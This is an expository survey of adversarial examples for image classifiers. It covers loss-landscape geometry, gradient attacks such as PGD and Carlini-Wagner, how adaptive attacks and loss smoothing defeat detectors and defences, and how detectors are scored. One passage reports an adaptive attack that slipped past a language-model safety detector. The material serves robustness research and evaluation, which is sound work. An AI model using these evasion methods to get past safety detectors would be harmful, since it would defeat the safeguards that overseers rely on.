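# Using loss-landscape geometry to detect adversarial inputs

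## Adversarial inputs, loss surfaces and how detectors are scored

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with a small deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and built one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. One of those networks, the image classifier AlexNet, labelled several slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

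A defender can make the model harder to fool or add a detector, which checks each input and rejects suspicious ones. One family of detectors uses the geometry of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Most attacks follow the gradient of this loss, so the altered inputs may collect in places where the loss has a recognisable shape, perhaps a narrow pit or a wide flat region. Whether a detector can use that shape depends on which loss it measures, which attack produced the input, and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

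### One point, three losses

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns one class from a fixed list. For an image, $x$ is a long list of pixel values. A neural network with weights $\theta$ first computes a raw score for each class $k$, the logit $Z_k(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{Z_k(x)}}{\sum_c e^{Z_c(x)}}$$

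The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a class $y$ is just

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p_y(x).$$

The loss is zero when the model gives class $y$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on labelled examples.

The formula needs a class to measure against, and with adversarial inputs there are three candidates. The true-label loss uses the correct class, the target-label loss uses the class the attacker wants, and the predicted-label loss uses whatever class the model outputs. Take a photograph of a cat that an attacker wants the model to call a dog:

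| Input | p(cat) | p(dog) | True-label loss | Target-label loss | Predicted-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.02 |
| Altered, just past the boundary | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Altered, confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The image in the last row has high loss on the true-label surface and low loss on the predicted-label surface, so "adversarial inputs have high loss" and "adversarial inputs have low loss" can both be true of it.

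The defender does not know the true class of an incoming image and can compute the loss only against the predicted label, or against each class in turn. The predicted-label loss is 0.02 for both the unmodified photograph and the adversarial image classified with high confidence, so this value alone cannot distinguish them. A geometric detector has to use how the loss changes around each image.

### Slopes, curvature, and a surface over inputs

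Hold the weights fixed and let the input vary, and the loss becomes a surface over the space of all possible inputs: the input loss surface. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel and gives the direction of steepest increase. Its Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the slope itself changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, combine the two to approximate the loss after a small change $r$:

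$$L(x+r, y) \approx L(x, y) + r^{T}\nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{T} H r$$

A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point. On a smooth surface, the gradient there is zero. A point with zero gradient is a minimum if the surface curves upwards in every direction (all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive), a maximum if it curves downwards in every direction, and a saddle point if it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) applies this distinction to attacks, noting that a plain gradient method halts at saddle points as well as at maxima. A point with low loss is not necessarily a minimum, since a point with a loss of 0.02 may be on a slope that continues down to 0.01.

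The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, write the boundary around a correctly classified input as the points where the true class $t$ and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores, $Z_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x) = 0$. On the predicted-label surface, a boundary is a ridge. If two classes share all the probability, each has probability one half at the boundary, so the loss there is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it decreases on both sides as one class becomes more probable.

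Holding the input data fixed and varying the weights gives a different loss surface. This surface is more familiar in machine learning, where researchers have long debated whether "flat minima" in weight space help a model generalise, but it offers little information about adversarial inputs. Yu and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, one trained normally and the other trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Both reached about 90% accuracy on clean images. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the ordinary network and 44.71% for the resistant one. The two networks' loss surfaces looked much alike over the weights, both wide and flat, but over the inputs the ordinary network had a deep, sharp pit around the image, while the resistant one had a broad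 basin.

Such plots can mislead because they show only two of an image's thousands of dimensions. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a defence built on random filters, follows the usual method of picking two random perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ and computing $L(x + au + bv, y)$ on a grid, in this case 41 by 41 points reaching 3/255 each way. The resulting surface is almost a plane. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that networks curve strongly in only a few directions and hardly at all in most others, which is also why random noise rarely fools them. A smooth plot along two random directions is therefore weak evidence about the directions an attacker would choose.

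### How attackers find these inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the true-label loss. The idea comes from linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. Because $n$ is large, the sum can change a lot even though each pixel changes little. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, this step raises the loss as much as any change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can. On handwritten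 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

For a deep network the step is only an approximation, and people disagree about how accurate it is. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. It concludes that the linear explanation is false. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still describe networks as approximately linear near the data, because the gradient lines up well with the shortest route across the boundary. The two findings are compatible, since a gradient can point in a good direction even where the surface bends along the way. Both sources find that the network's behavior varies more in adversarial directions than in random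 ones, which is useful for detection.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x^{(s)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Despite its name, this version of projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs the true-label loss surface toward a maximum. An attacker with a target class replaces $y$ with the target and the plus sign with a minus, so the attack descends the target-label surface. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) uses PGD as a measuring tool, to trace the steepest routes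 up the loss surface.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an attack with a different aim. For a target class $t$ it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, until the target leads by $\kappa$. Beyond that point only the first term has a slope, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the optimization tends to settle where the lead is about $\kappa$. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ that still produces a misclassification. With $\kappa = 0$ the result lies barely past the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*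 (2019) notes that a slight further change may undo it. A large $\kappa$ gives a high-confidence adversarial input.

These attacks solve two different problems. The fast gradient sign method and PGD raise the loss as far as they can while keeping $\|r\| \leq \epsilon$. A minimum-distance attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's with $\kappa = 0$ or the original search by Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest $r$ that flips the label. It ends near the middle row of the table above, on the shoulder of the ridge, whereas a successful PGD run with a large $\epsilon$ is more likely to end near the bottom row. Both results are called "adversarial", but their geometry differs greatly, so a detector tuned on one may miss the other.

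### Who makes the minimum

An adversarial perturbation changes the input $x$ and leaves the model's weights alone. Because the weights fix the loss surface, the attacker only moves the input to another point on an existing surface. Yu and colleagues make the same observation when they call adversarial examples "naturally existed" points. *GradID* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based detector, states that the perturbation "results in local minima in the loss landscape", which is wrong if read literally because a perturbation cannot create minima.

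The surface changes only when the weights change, which in practice means training. (An attacker with access to the stored weights could also flip bits in them, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, place that outside the study of adversarial examples, along with backdoors.) So the phrase "attacker-created minimum" can refer to several quite different situations:

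- Ordinary training left a low region in the surface, and the attacker found it. "Created" is the wrong word here, though this is the usual case.
- The attacker poisoned the training data and so put the low region there, as with a backdoor.
- The defender altered the training to plant a weakness where attacks will converge, a trapdoor. The attack ends in the minimum, but the attacker did not make it.
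- The minimum belongs to a function the attacker wrote down. Carlini and Wagner start their search from several random points because it can get stuck in a local minimum, and they mean a minimum of their own objective, which mixes distance with logits. It need not be a minimum of the model's loss at all.

The loss surface also depends on the label used to compute it. The statement in *GradID* could hold for the loss on the target or predicted label, but the same successful attack increases the loss on the true label.

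### Attackers who know about the detector

A static attacker targets only the model, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and tries to defeat both together. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, divides attackers more finely, by whether they have zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge.

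In practice this can take one extra term. *USAD* (2026), which tests a statistical detector, subtracts the detector's statistic from the classification loss and runs PGD on the difference. For a single input with detector score $S$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; L(x+r, y) - S(x+r)$$

and so looks for a point that is misclassified and unsuspicious at once. The budget is the same as before.

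A detector that works against static attacks can fail completely against adaptive ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector for unsafe inputs to language models and tests it against an adaptive attack. On 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against one model and 94% against another, and the detector flagged none of the attempts. The paper therefore claims only to detect non-adaptive inputs. Carlini and colleagues write that evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". This concern applies even to strong off-the-shelf tests. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, as the standard tool behind the RobustBench benchmark. But AutoAttack targets the classifier, so running it unchanged on a model with a separate detector is still only a static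 test.

A failed adaptive attack is also ambiguous, because the detector may be good or its score may have gradients that are useless for optimisation, a problem known as gradient masking. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting the attack's success rate, so that a weak attack is not mistaken for a good detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a general reason to doubt very strong claims about detectors. It calls a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ around an image if the detector accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels everything within $\epsilon$ of it. Such a detector could be used to correctly classify any version of the image altered by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is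 right. If the detector rejects it, we can search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for a point the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean image is that close. Any accepted point is at most $\epsilon$ from the clean image, so its label is also right.

The result is a classifier that resists attacks of size $\epsilon/2$. The search is far too slow to run in practice, but the result can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art.

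### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score, and the defender picks a threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines the ROC curve as the plot of these two rates against each other for every possible threshold.

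The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, as the medical-statistics article *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. If a detector scores 90% of adversarial inputs above every clean input and the remaining 10% below every clean input, its AUC is 0.9 and it catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If a second detector scores every adversarial input above 90% of the clean inputs but below the top 10%, its AUC is also 0.9, but it catches no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is therefore often more useful to a defender than the AUC.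 Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend computing the AUC only up to false-positive rates that a defender could tolerate.

A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate don't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

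This is the base-rate problem, which the security researcher Stefan Axelsson raised for network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) finds in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning systems in that field still have false-positive rates of around 1%. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be genuine. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a detector with that rate would raise on average one false alarm on the whole set, far too few to measure the rate with any confidence.

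## Where gradient attacks stop and what makes them stall

A detector that looks for a certain shape in the loss surface works only if attacks end in places with that shape. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues studied where PGD ends, using five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, so the allowed region around an image is a box. Inside each box they picked 100,000 starting points uniformly at random, and from each one they ran PGD to increase the true-label loss until it stopped rising. They did this on networks trained normally and on networks trained adversarially, meaning on images that PGD has altered.

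For any one image, the final losses were very close together, with no outliers. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no figure for the spread. Adversarial training lowered the final losses a lot, but they were still tightly clustered. Two end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points, so PGD had found separate peaks, but even there the loss stayed well above its value at a random point.

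Gradient attacks on an image don't all end near the same point, so a detector can't find them by checking one location. Their common feature is the loss at their end points, measured against the true label, and a defender who doesn't know that label can't compute it.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher loss peaks than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

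### What later attacks changed

The conjecture held up fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' own networks and badly for many others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps on the Mądry networks with seven different fixed step sizes. The loss again levelled off quickly, but a variant called Auto-PGD reached a higher loss every time. Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

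A plateau is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found a peak. Attacks are usually compared by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. AutoAttack lowered it only slightly for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, from the published 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Across 49 published models, 13 lost more than 10 percentage points, including 8 that lost more than 30. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

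Restarts also matter more than the tight histograms suggest, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted class of an image near the decision boundary. In the original MNIST tests, 20 restarts of a 100-step attack cut robust accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. Later attacks made restarts more effective by varying something other than the starting noise. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) begins each run by pushing the model's outputs in a random direction. The first start is sometimes worse than a random one, but the method does better than random starts as the number of restarts grows. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) aims each restart at a different wrong class, and gives toy cases in which ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 75% or 25% of the time.

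Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, saw the same early plateau on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The loss levelled off within 20 steps. Durgule also argues that loss curves reveal little about robustness, because two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the losses come from attacks with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the accuracies from attacks with $\epsilon = 0.2$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves.

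### Stopping at the edge of the box

An attack can end at a point that is not a peak of the loss, as happens with a linear model. The model's slope $w$ is the same everywhere, so PGD moves each pixel in the direction of its slope until the pixel reaches its limit. The attack ends at a corner of the box, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The gradient there is still $w$, and the loss would keep rising if the attack could continue. PGD stops because the projection undoes each further step.

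The right test for such an end point has to take the box into account. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use the largest gain that the local slope still promises anywhere in the box $B$. For an original image $x$ and a current point $x'$, this is

$$c(x') = \max_{z \in B}\,(z - x')^T \nabla L(x') = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_1 - (x' - x)^T \nabla L(x')$$

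where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Suppose an image has two pixels, with slopes 3 and −2, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. At the original image $c$ is 0.5. Once the first pixel has moved up by 0.1 it is 0.2, and once the second has moved down by 0.1 it is zero.

$c$ is zero exactly when every pixel either has zero slope or is already at the limit its slope points towards. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* derives the same condition from the standard theory of constrained optimisation. The condition is first-order, so a saddle point inside the box also satisfies it.

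Wang and colleagues followed PGD on 20 CIFAR-10 images and found that $c$ fell steadily towards zero, while the losses settled at widely different values. This is consistent with the restart experiment, which compared many runs around one image, whereas here each run starts from a different image. No particular loss value therefore shows that an attack has finished. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) reports that PGD-type searches stay close to the edge of the region and keep stepping outwards, as they would if the nearest peak in the loss lay outside it.

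Targeted PGD, which descends the target-label surface, often stops at the edge of the box, where the loss is still falling outward. Such a point is not a local minimum, and a detector that probes the surface in all directions would find a slope there. The defender cannot compute $c$ instead, because the formula needs the original image and $\epsilon$, and the defender receives only the altered image.

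### Where the gradient fades

An attack can also stall because the slope itself disappears. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is simply the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. Carried back to the pixels, this gives

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x Z_k$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, none of the coefficients is larger than 0.02 in size. At a probability of 0.999999, none is larger than one millionth. The loss around a confidently classified image is therefore almost flat, even when the logits change steeply.

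In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry, and a slope of $10^{-30}$ has the same sign as a slope of 1. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision. When the correct class leads its nearest rival by about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient vanishes. At a lead of roughly 100, the other probabilities round to zero as well. The whole gradient is then zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD doesn't change any pixels.

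Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged but can still produce this failure. Croce and Hein studied a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD barely worked because nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. After they divided the logits by a constant, the attack succeeded far more often. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the same model with 100 steps of PGD in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Its accuracy fell from 81.30% on clean images to 79.12% when PGD used the cross-entropy and to 40.07% when PGD used a logit margin.

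The margin loss, $\max_{k \neq y} Z_k - Z_y$, comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as confidence grows, although a sufficiently extreme rescaling could still break it. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any rescaling. On one model, this lowered robust accuracy under Auto-PGD to 0.00%, from 89.48% with the cross-entropy. Yu, Xu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step, which gave 40.12% on the same model.

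These are extreme cases. In the 2025 comparison, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowered robust accuracy by only one to three points for most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and raised it slightly for a few. These models are presumably not confident enough for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish.

The same formula applies to a defender who measures the predicted-label loss. Whatever class the model outputs, the gradient of that loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A clean image and an adversarial image pushed well past the boundary can therefore both sit on nearly flat ground, so flatness alone cannot separate them. (The next section follows one attack from the sharp boundary into this flat region.)

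### A proof for randomly initialised networks

Why PGD so rarely gets stuck at a bad point is partly a mathematical question. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, answered it for a very simple case: a network with one hidden layer, random untrained weights and a squared-error loss. The allowed region is a ball, $\|r\|_2 \leq \epsilon$, instead of a box. (The paper flips the sign of the loss, so its "local minimum" is what the attacker would call a peak.)

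The proof starts inside the ball, where the gradient doesn't vanish. Each step therefore raises the loss by at least an amount proportional to the step size $\eta$, and the search must eventually reach the surface. There it can stop only where the gradient points straight along the radius, either outwards at a peak or inwards at one of the worst points on the surface for the attacker. Near both kinds of point, the loss along the surface curves the same way in every direction, which rules out saddle points.

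The attack avoids the worst points because the gradient has nearly the same direction everywhere in a small enough ball. A search that starts inside the ball therefore moves steadily one way and cannot arrive on the opposite side. With high probability, PGD comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a peak after at most order $1/\eta^2$ steps.

The scale of the inputs matters because attackers usually choose $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the input's size. If all inputs shrink, the ball shrinks with them, and the gradient's direction varies less across it. Below some threshold, the surface has only one peak. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs of scale 0.01, the surface had a single peak even when the allowed change was ten times the size of the input. On MNIST, with a more realistic network, Deng and colleagues deliberately started PGD at the worst points. It escaped easily at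 an input scale of 0.1, but with much larger inputs, escape was difficult even when the allowed change was a thousandth of the input's size. Escape also became much harder after many rounds of adversarial training.

The theorem is of limited use for explaining trained networks. It requires a hidden layer with on the order of $d^{5/2}$ units for $d$ pixels, or around 17 million for a 784-pixel MNIST image, up to a constant factor. It also assumes that the network's error stays above some positive value throughout the ball, which rules out the fading gradient. Deng and colleagues suggest that their result partly explains the similar losses in the restart experiment, since smaller inputs bring the peaks closer together. But Mądry and colleagues found peaks with similar losses that were far apart, so something else must explain the similarity in trained networks.

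### Defences that stall the search

Some defences work mainly by spoiling the gradient, whether their designers intended it or not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found this in 7 of the 9 defences it examined from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. It distinguishes three mechanisms, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines as follows:

- **Shattered gradients:** the defence contains a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
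- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence randomises the network or its input, so the gradient differs on every run.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the defence often feeds the network's output back in as input several times, and the gradient shrinks or grows with each pass.

None of these removes the adversarial inputs. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that such a defence only makes them harder to find.

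Attackers usually handle a randomised defence by computing the gradient several times at the same point and averaging the results. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) found in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that this is often not enough, because the averaged surface can still be rugged. They studied six defences, four of which add random noise inside the network. The other two are deterministic but make the loss change abruptly, one with a discontinuous activation function and the other with an extra layer in front of the model.

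Their attack replaces the loss at a point by its average over a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde{L}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x + \eta, y)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The attack adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ to 16 copies of the current image, averages their gradients, and takes an ordinary PGD step along the sign of the average. If $\sigma$ is too small, the copies all lie on the same bump in the loss surface and averaging does not smooth the gradient, and if it is too large, the copies are too unlike the image to give a useful direction.

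Smoothing lowered robust accuracy in every comparison. With 10 steps, it fell from 58.0% to 33.1% for the discontinuous activation function on CIFAR-10. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where one noisy defence fell from 39.0% to 10.8% with 100 steps. In some cases, most of the drop came from running PGD for longer. Another noisy defence had 56.1% robust accuracy after 10 ordinary steps and 20.5% after 100, and smoothing the 100-step attack lowered it by only another 2.3 points.

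Attacks on randomised defences worked best when they averaged gradients over both repeated evaluations at the same point and noisy copies of the input. Robust accuracy for one defence was 46.6% under plain PGD, 39.5% with 16 repeated gradients, 39.7% with 16 noisy copies, and 21.3% with both. The combined attack computes 256 gradients per step, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. But Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried 32 samples of each kind alone, and neither matched the combination.

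The smoothed attack did not reduce every defence to zero. The strongest one on CIFAR-10 kept 37.6% after 100 smoothed steps. It may be truly robust, or the attack may still handle its surface badly. Robustness doesn't seem to require a rugged surface, since Eustratiadis and colleagues also plotted the nine highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench and present their surfaces as smooth.

### What a failed attack shows

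A successful attack finds an adversarial input within $\epsilon$, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because a search with a different loss, step size or set of starting points might find one. Robust accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower that bound.

Some failures are clearly due to the attack. If the attacker may change pixels without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies image classifiers for voting, ran this check on a small network. Every iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss failed it, and one left 16% of images correctly classified. Another warning sign is an attack without access to gradients that succeeds where PGD fails. Croce and Hein noticed a third sign on some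 defences, where PGD did best with a step of $2\epsilon$, which is so large that the attack amounts to a random search.

Passing such checks is not conclusive either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against treating five common symptoms of masking as a complete test, because some masked defences don't show them.

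Stalled attacks are also a problem for geometric detectors. An attack that stalls early leaves its inputs in the flat region of the loss landscape around the original image, so a detector tuned on them may learn to recognize only stalled attacks.

A lower bound on robust accuracy needs a proof about every input in the box. Croce and Hein's survey includes an MNIST network for which such a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. They judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. For most of the networks in their survey, the only robust accuracy figure comes from the attack.

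## One attack followed step by step: sharp at the boundary, flat beyond it

A PGD run passes through a series of images before its end point, and an attacker can stop at any of them. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, measured the sharpness of the loss at every step of such a run. It rose until the predicted class changed, then fell almost to zero while the attack carried on. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, had already described this rise and fall. The valley in their title is the flat region past the boundary, where the model is highly confident in a wrong class. (Walter and colleagues presented the later paper at ICLR 2026.)

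### Relative sharpness

Their measure concerns the weights of the last layer. Everything before that layer turns an image $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix $w$ to give the logits, $Z = w\phi$, and the softmax turns those into probabilities. Relative sharpness is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \, \mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to $w$, the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up its diagonal entries, and $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. A large $\kappa$ means that the loss bends strongly when the weights move a little and the image stays the same. The factor $\|w\|^2$ is there because rescaling a network's layers can change the raw curvature without changing any output.

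For the cross-entropy, $H$ has a short formula. Let $w_j$ be the row of $w$ that produces the logit of class $j$. The first derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,\phi$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the label's class and 0 for every other class. Since $y_j$ is a constant, it disappears from the second derivative. Differentiating again with respect to $w_j$ gives $p_j(1-p_j)\,\phi\phi^T$, and the trace of $\phi\phi^T$ is $\|\phi\|^2$. Adding up the classes gives

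$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \cdot \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \cdot \|\phi\|^2$$

Relative sharpness is the same whether the loss uses the true, target or predicted label, so a defender can compute it without knowing the correct class. The computation takes one run of the model.

The weight norm is the same for every image, so images differ only in their features and in the middle factor, which we can call the confidence sum. With two classes it behaves like this:

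| Probability of the top class | Confidence sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 |

The confidence sum is largest at the decision boundary and approaches zero as the model becomes confident, whether or not the model is right. The sum is about 0.04 for both the cat photograph from the first section and its adversarial version with a probability of 0.98 for "dog". The version just past the boundary has a sum of 0.51.

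With more than two classes, the sum equals $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. It is largest when all classes are equally likely, reaching 0.9 for ten classes. If the feature norms are equal, the loss is therefore sharper at an unaltered photograph that the model cannot classify at all than at an adversarial image on the boundary between two classes.

### Ten steps across the boundary

In the main experiment, Walter and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 10 steps of 2/255 each, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The average sharpness rose to a peak, then dropped to nearly zero. The true-label loss kept rising and then levelled off.

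In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, sharpness began to fall around step 3. A pixel needs four steps of 2/255 to reach its limit, so the attack seems to cross the boundary before using its full budget, then use the rest to push the image further into the wrong class. By the end, the true-label loss is in the tens. A loss of 20 means the model gives the correct class a probability of about two in a billion.

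"Flat" is a slightly misleading word for these end points. Relative sharpness contains only second derivatives, so a value near zero means that the surface doesn't bend, and a steep, straight slope doesn't bend either. When a wrong class $k$ has a probability near 1 and the correct class $y$ a probability near 0, the gradient formula from the previous section reduces to

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) \approx \nabla_x Z_k - \nabla_x Z_y$$

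which need not be small at all. On the true-label surface, the end point can therefore lie on a steep slope, and the loss probably levels off because the image has reached the edge of its box. On the predicted-label surface, the same point lies on level ground. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in the flat valleys, but this holds only for the predicted-label loss.

The experiment also doesn't show that PGD ends in a local minimum. Curvature can be low at a minimum, on a plateau or on a slope, and the measurements can't be used to tell which one this is.

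### Other networks

Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more architectures (WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) and on CIFAR-100. Sharpness ended near zero in every case. On CIFAR-100, though, the unaltered images already lie in a rather sharp region, presumably because the model classifies them with less confidence. Sharpness values are in the thousands on CIFAR-100 and around a hundred on CIFAR-10, so a detector would need a new threshold for each model and dataset.

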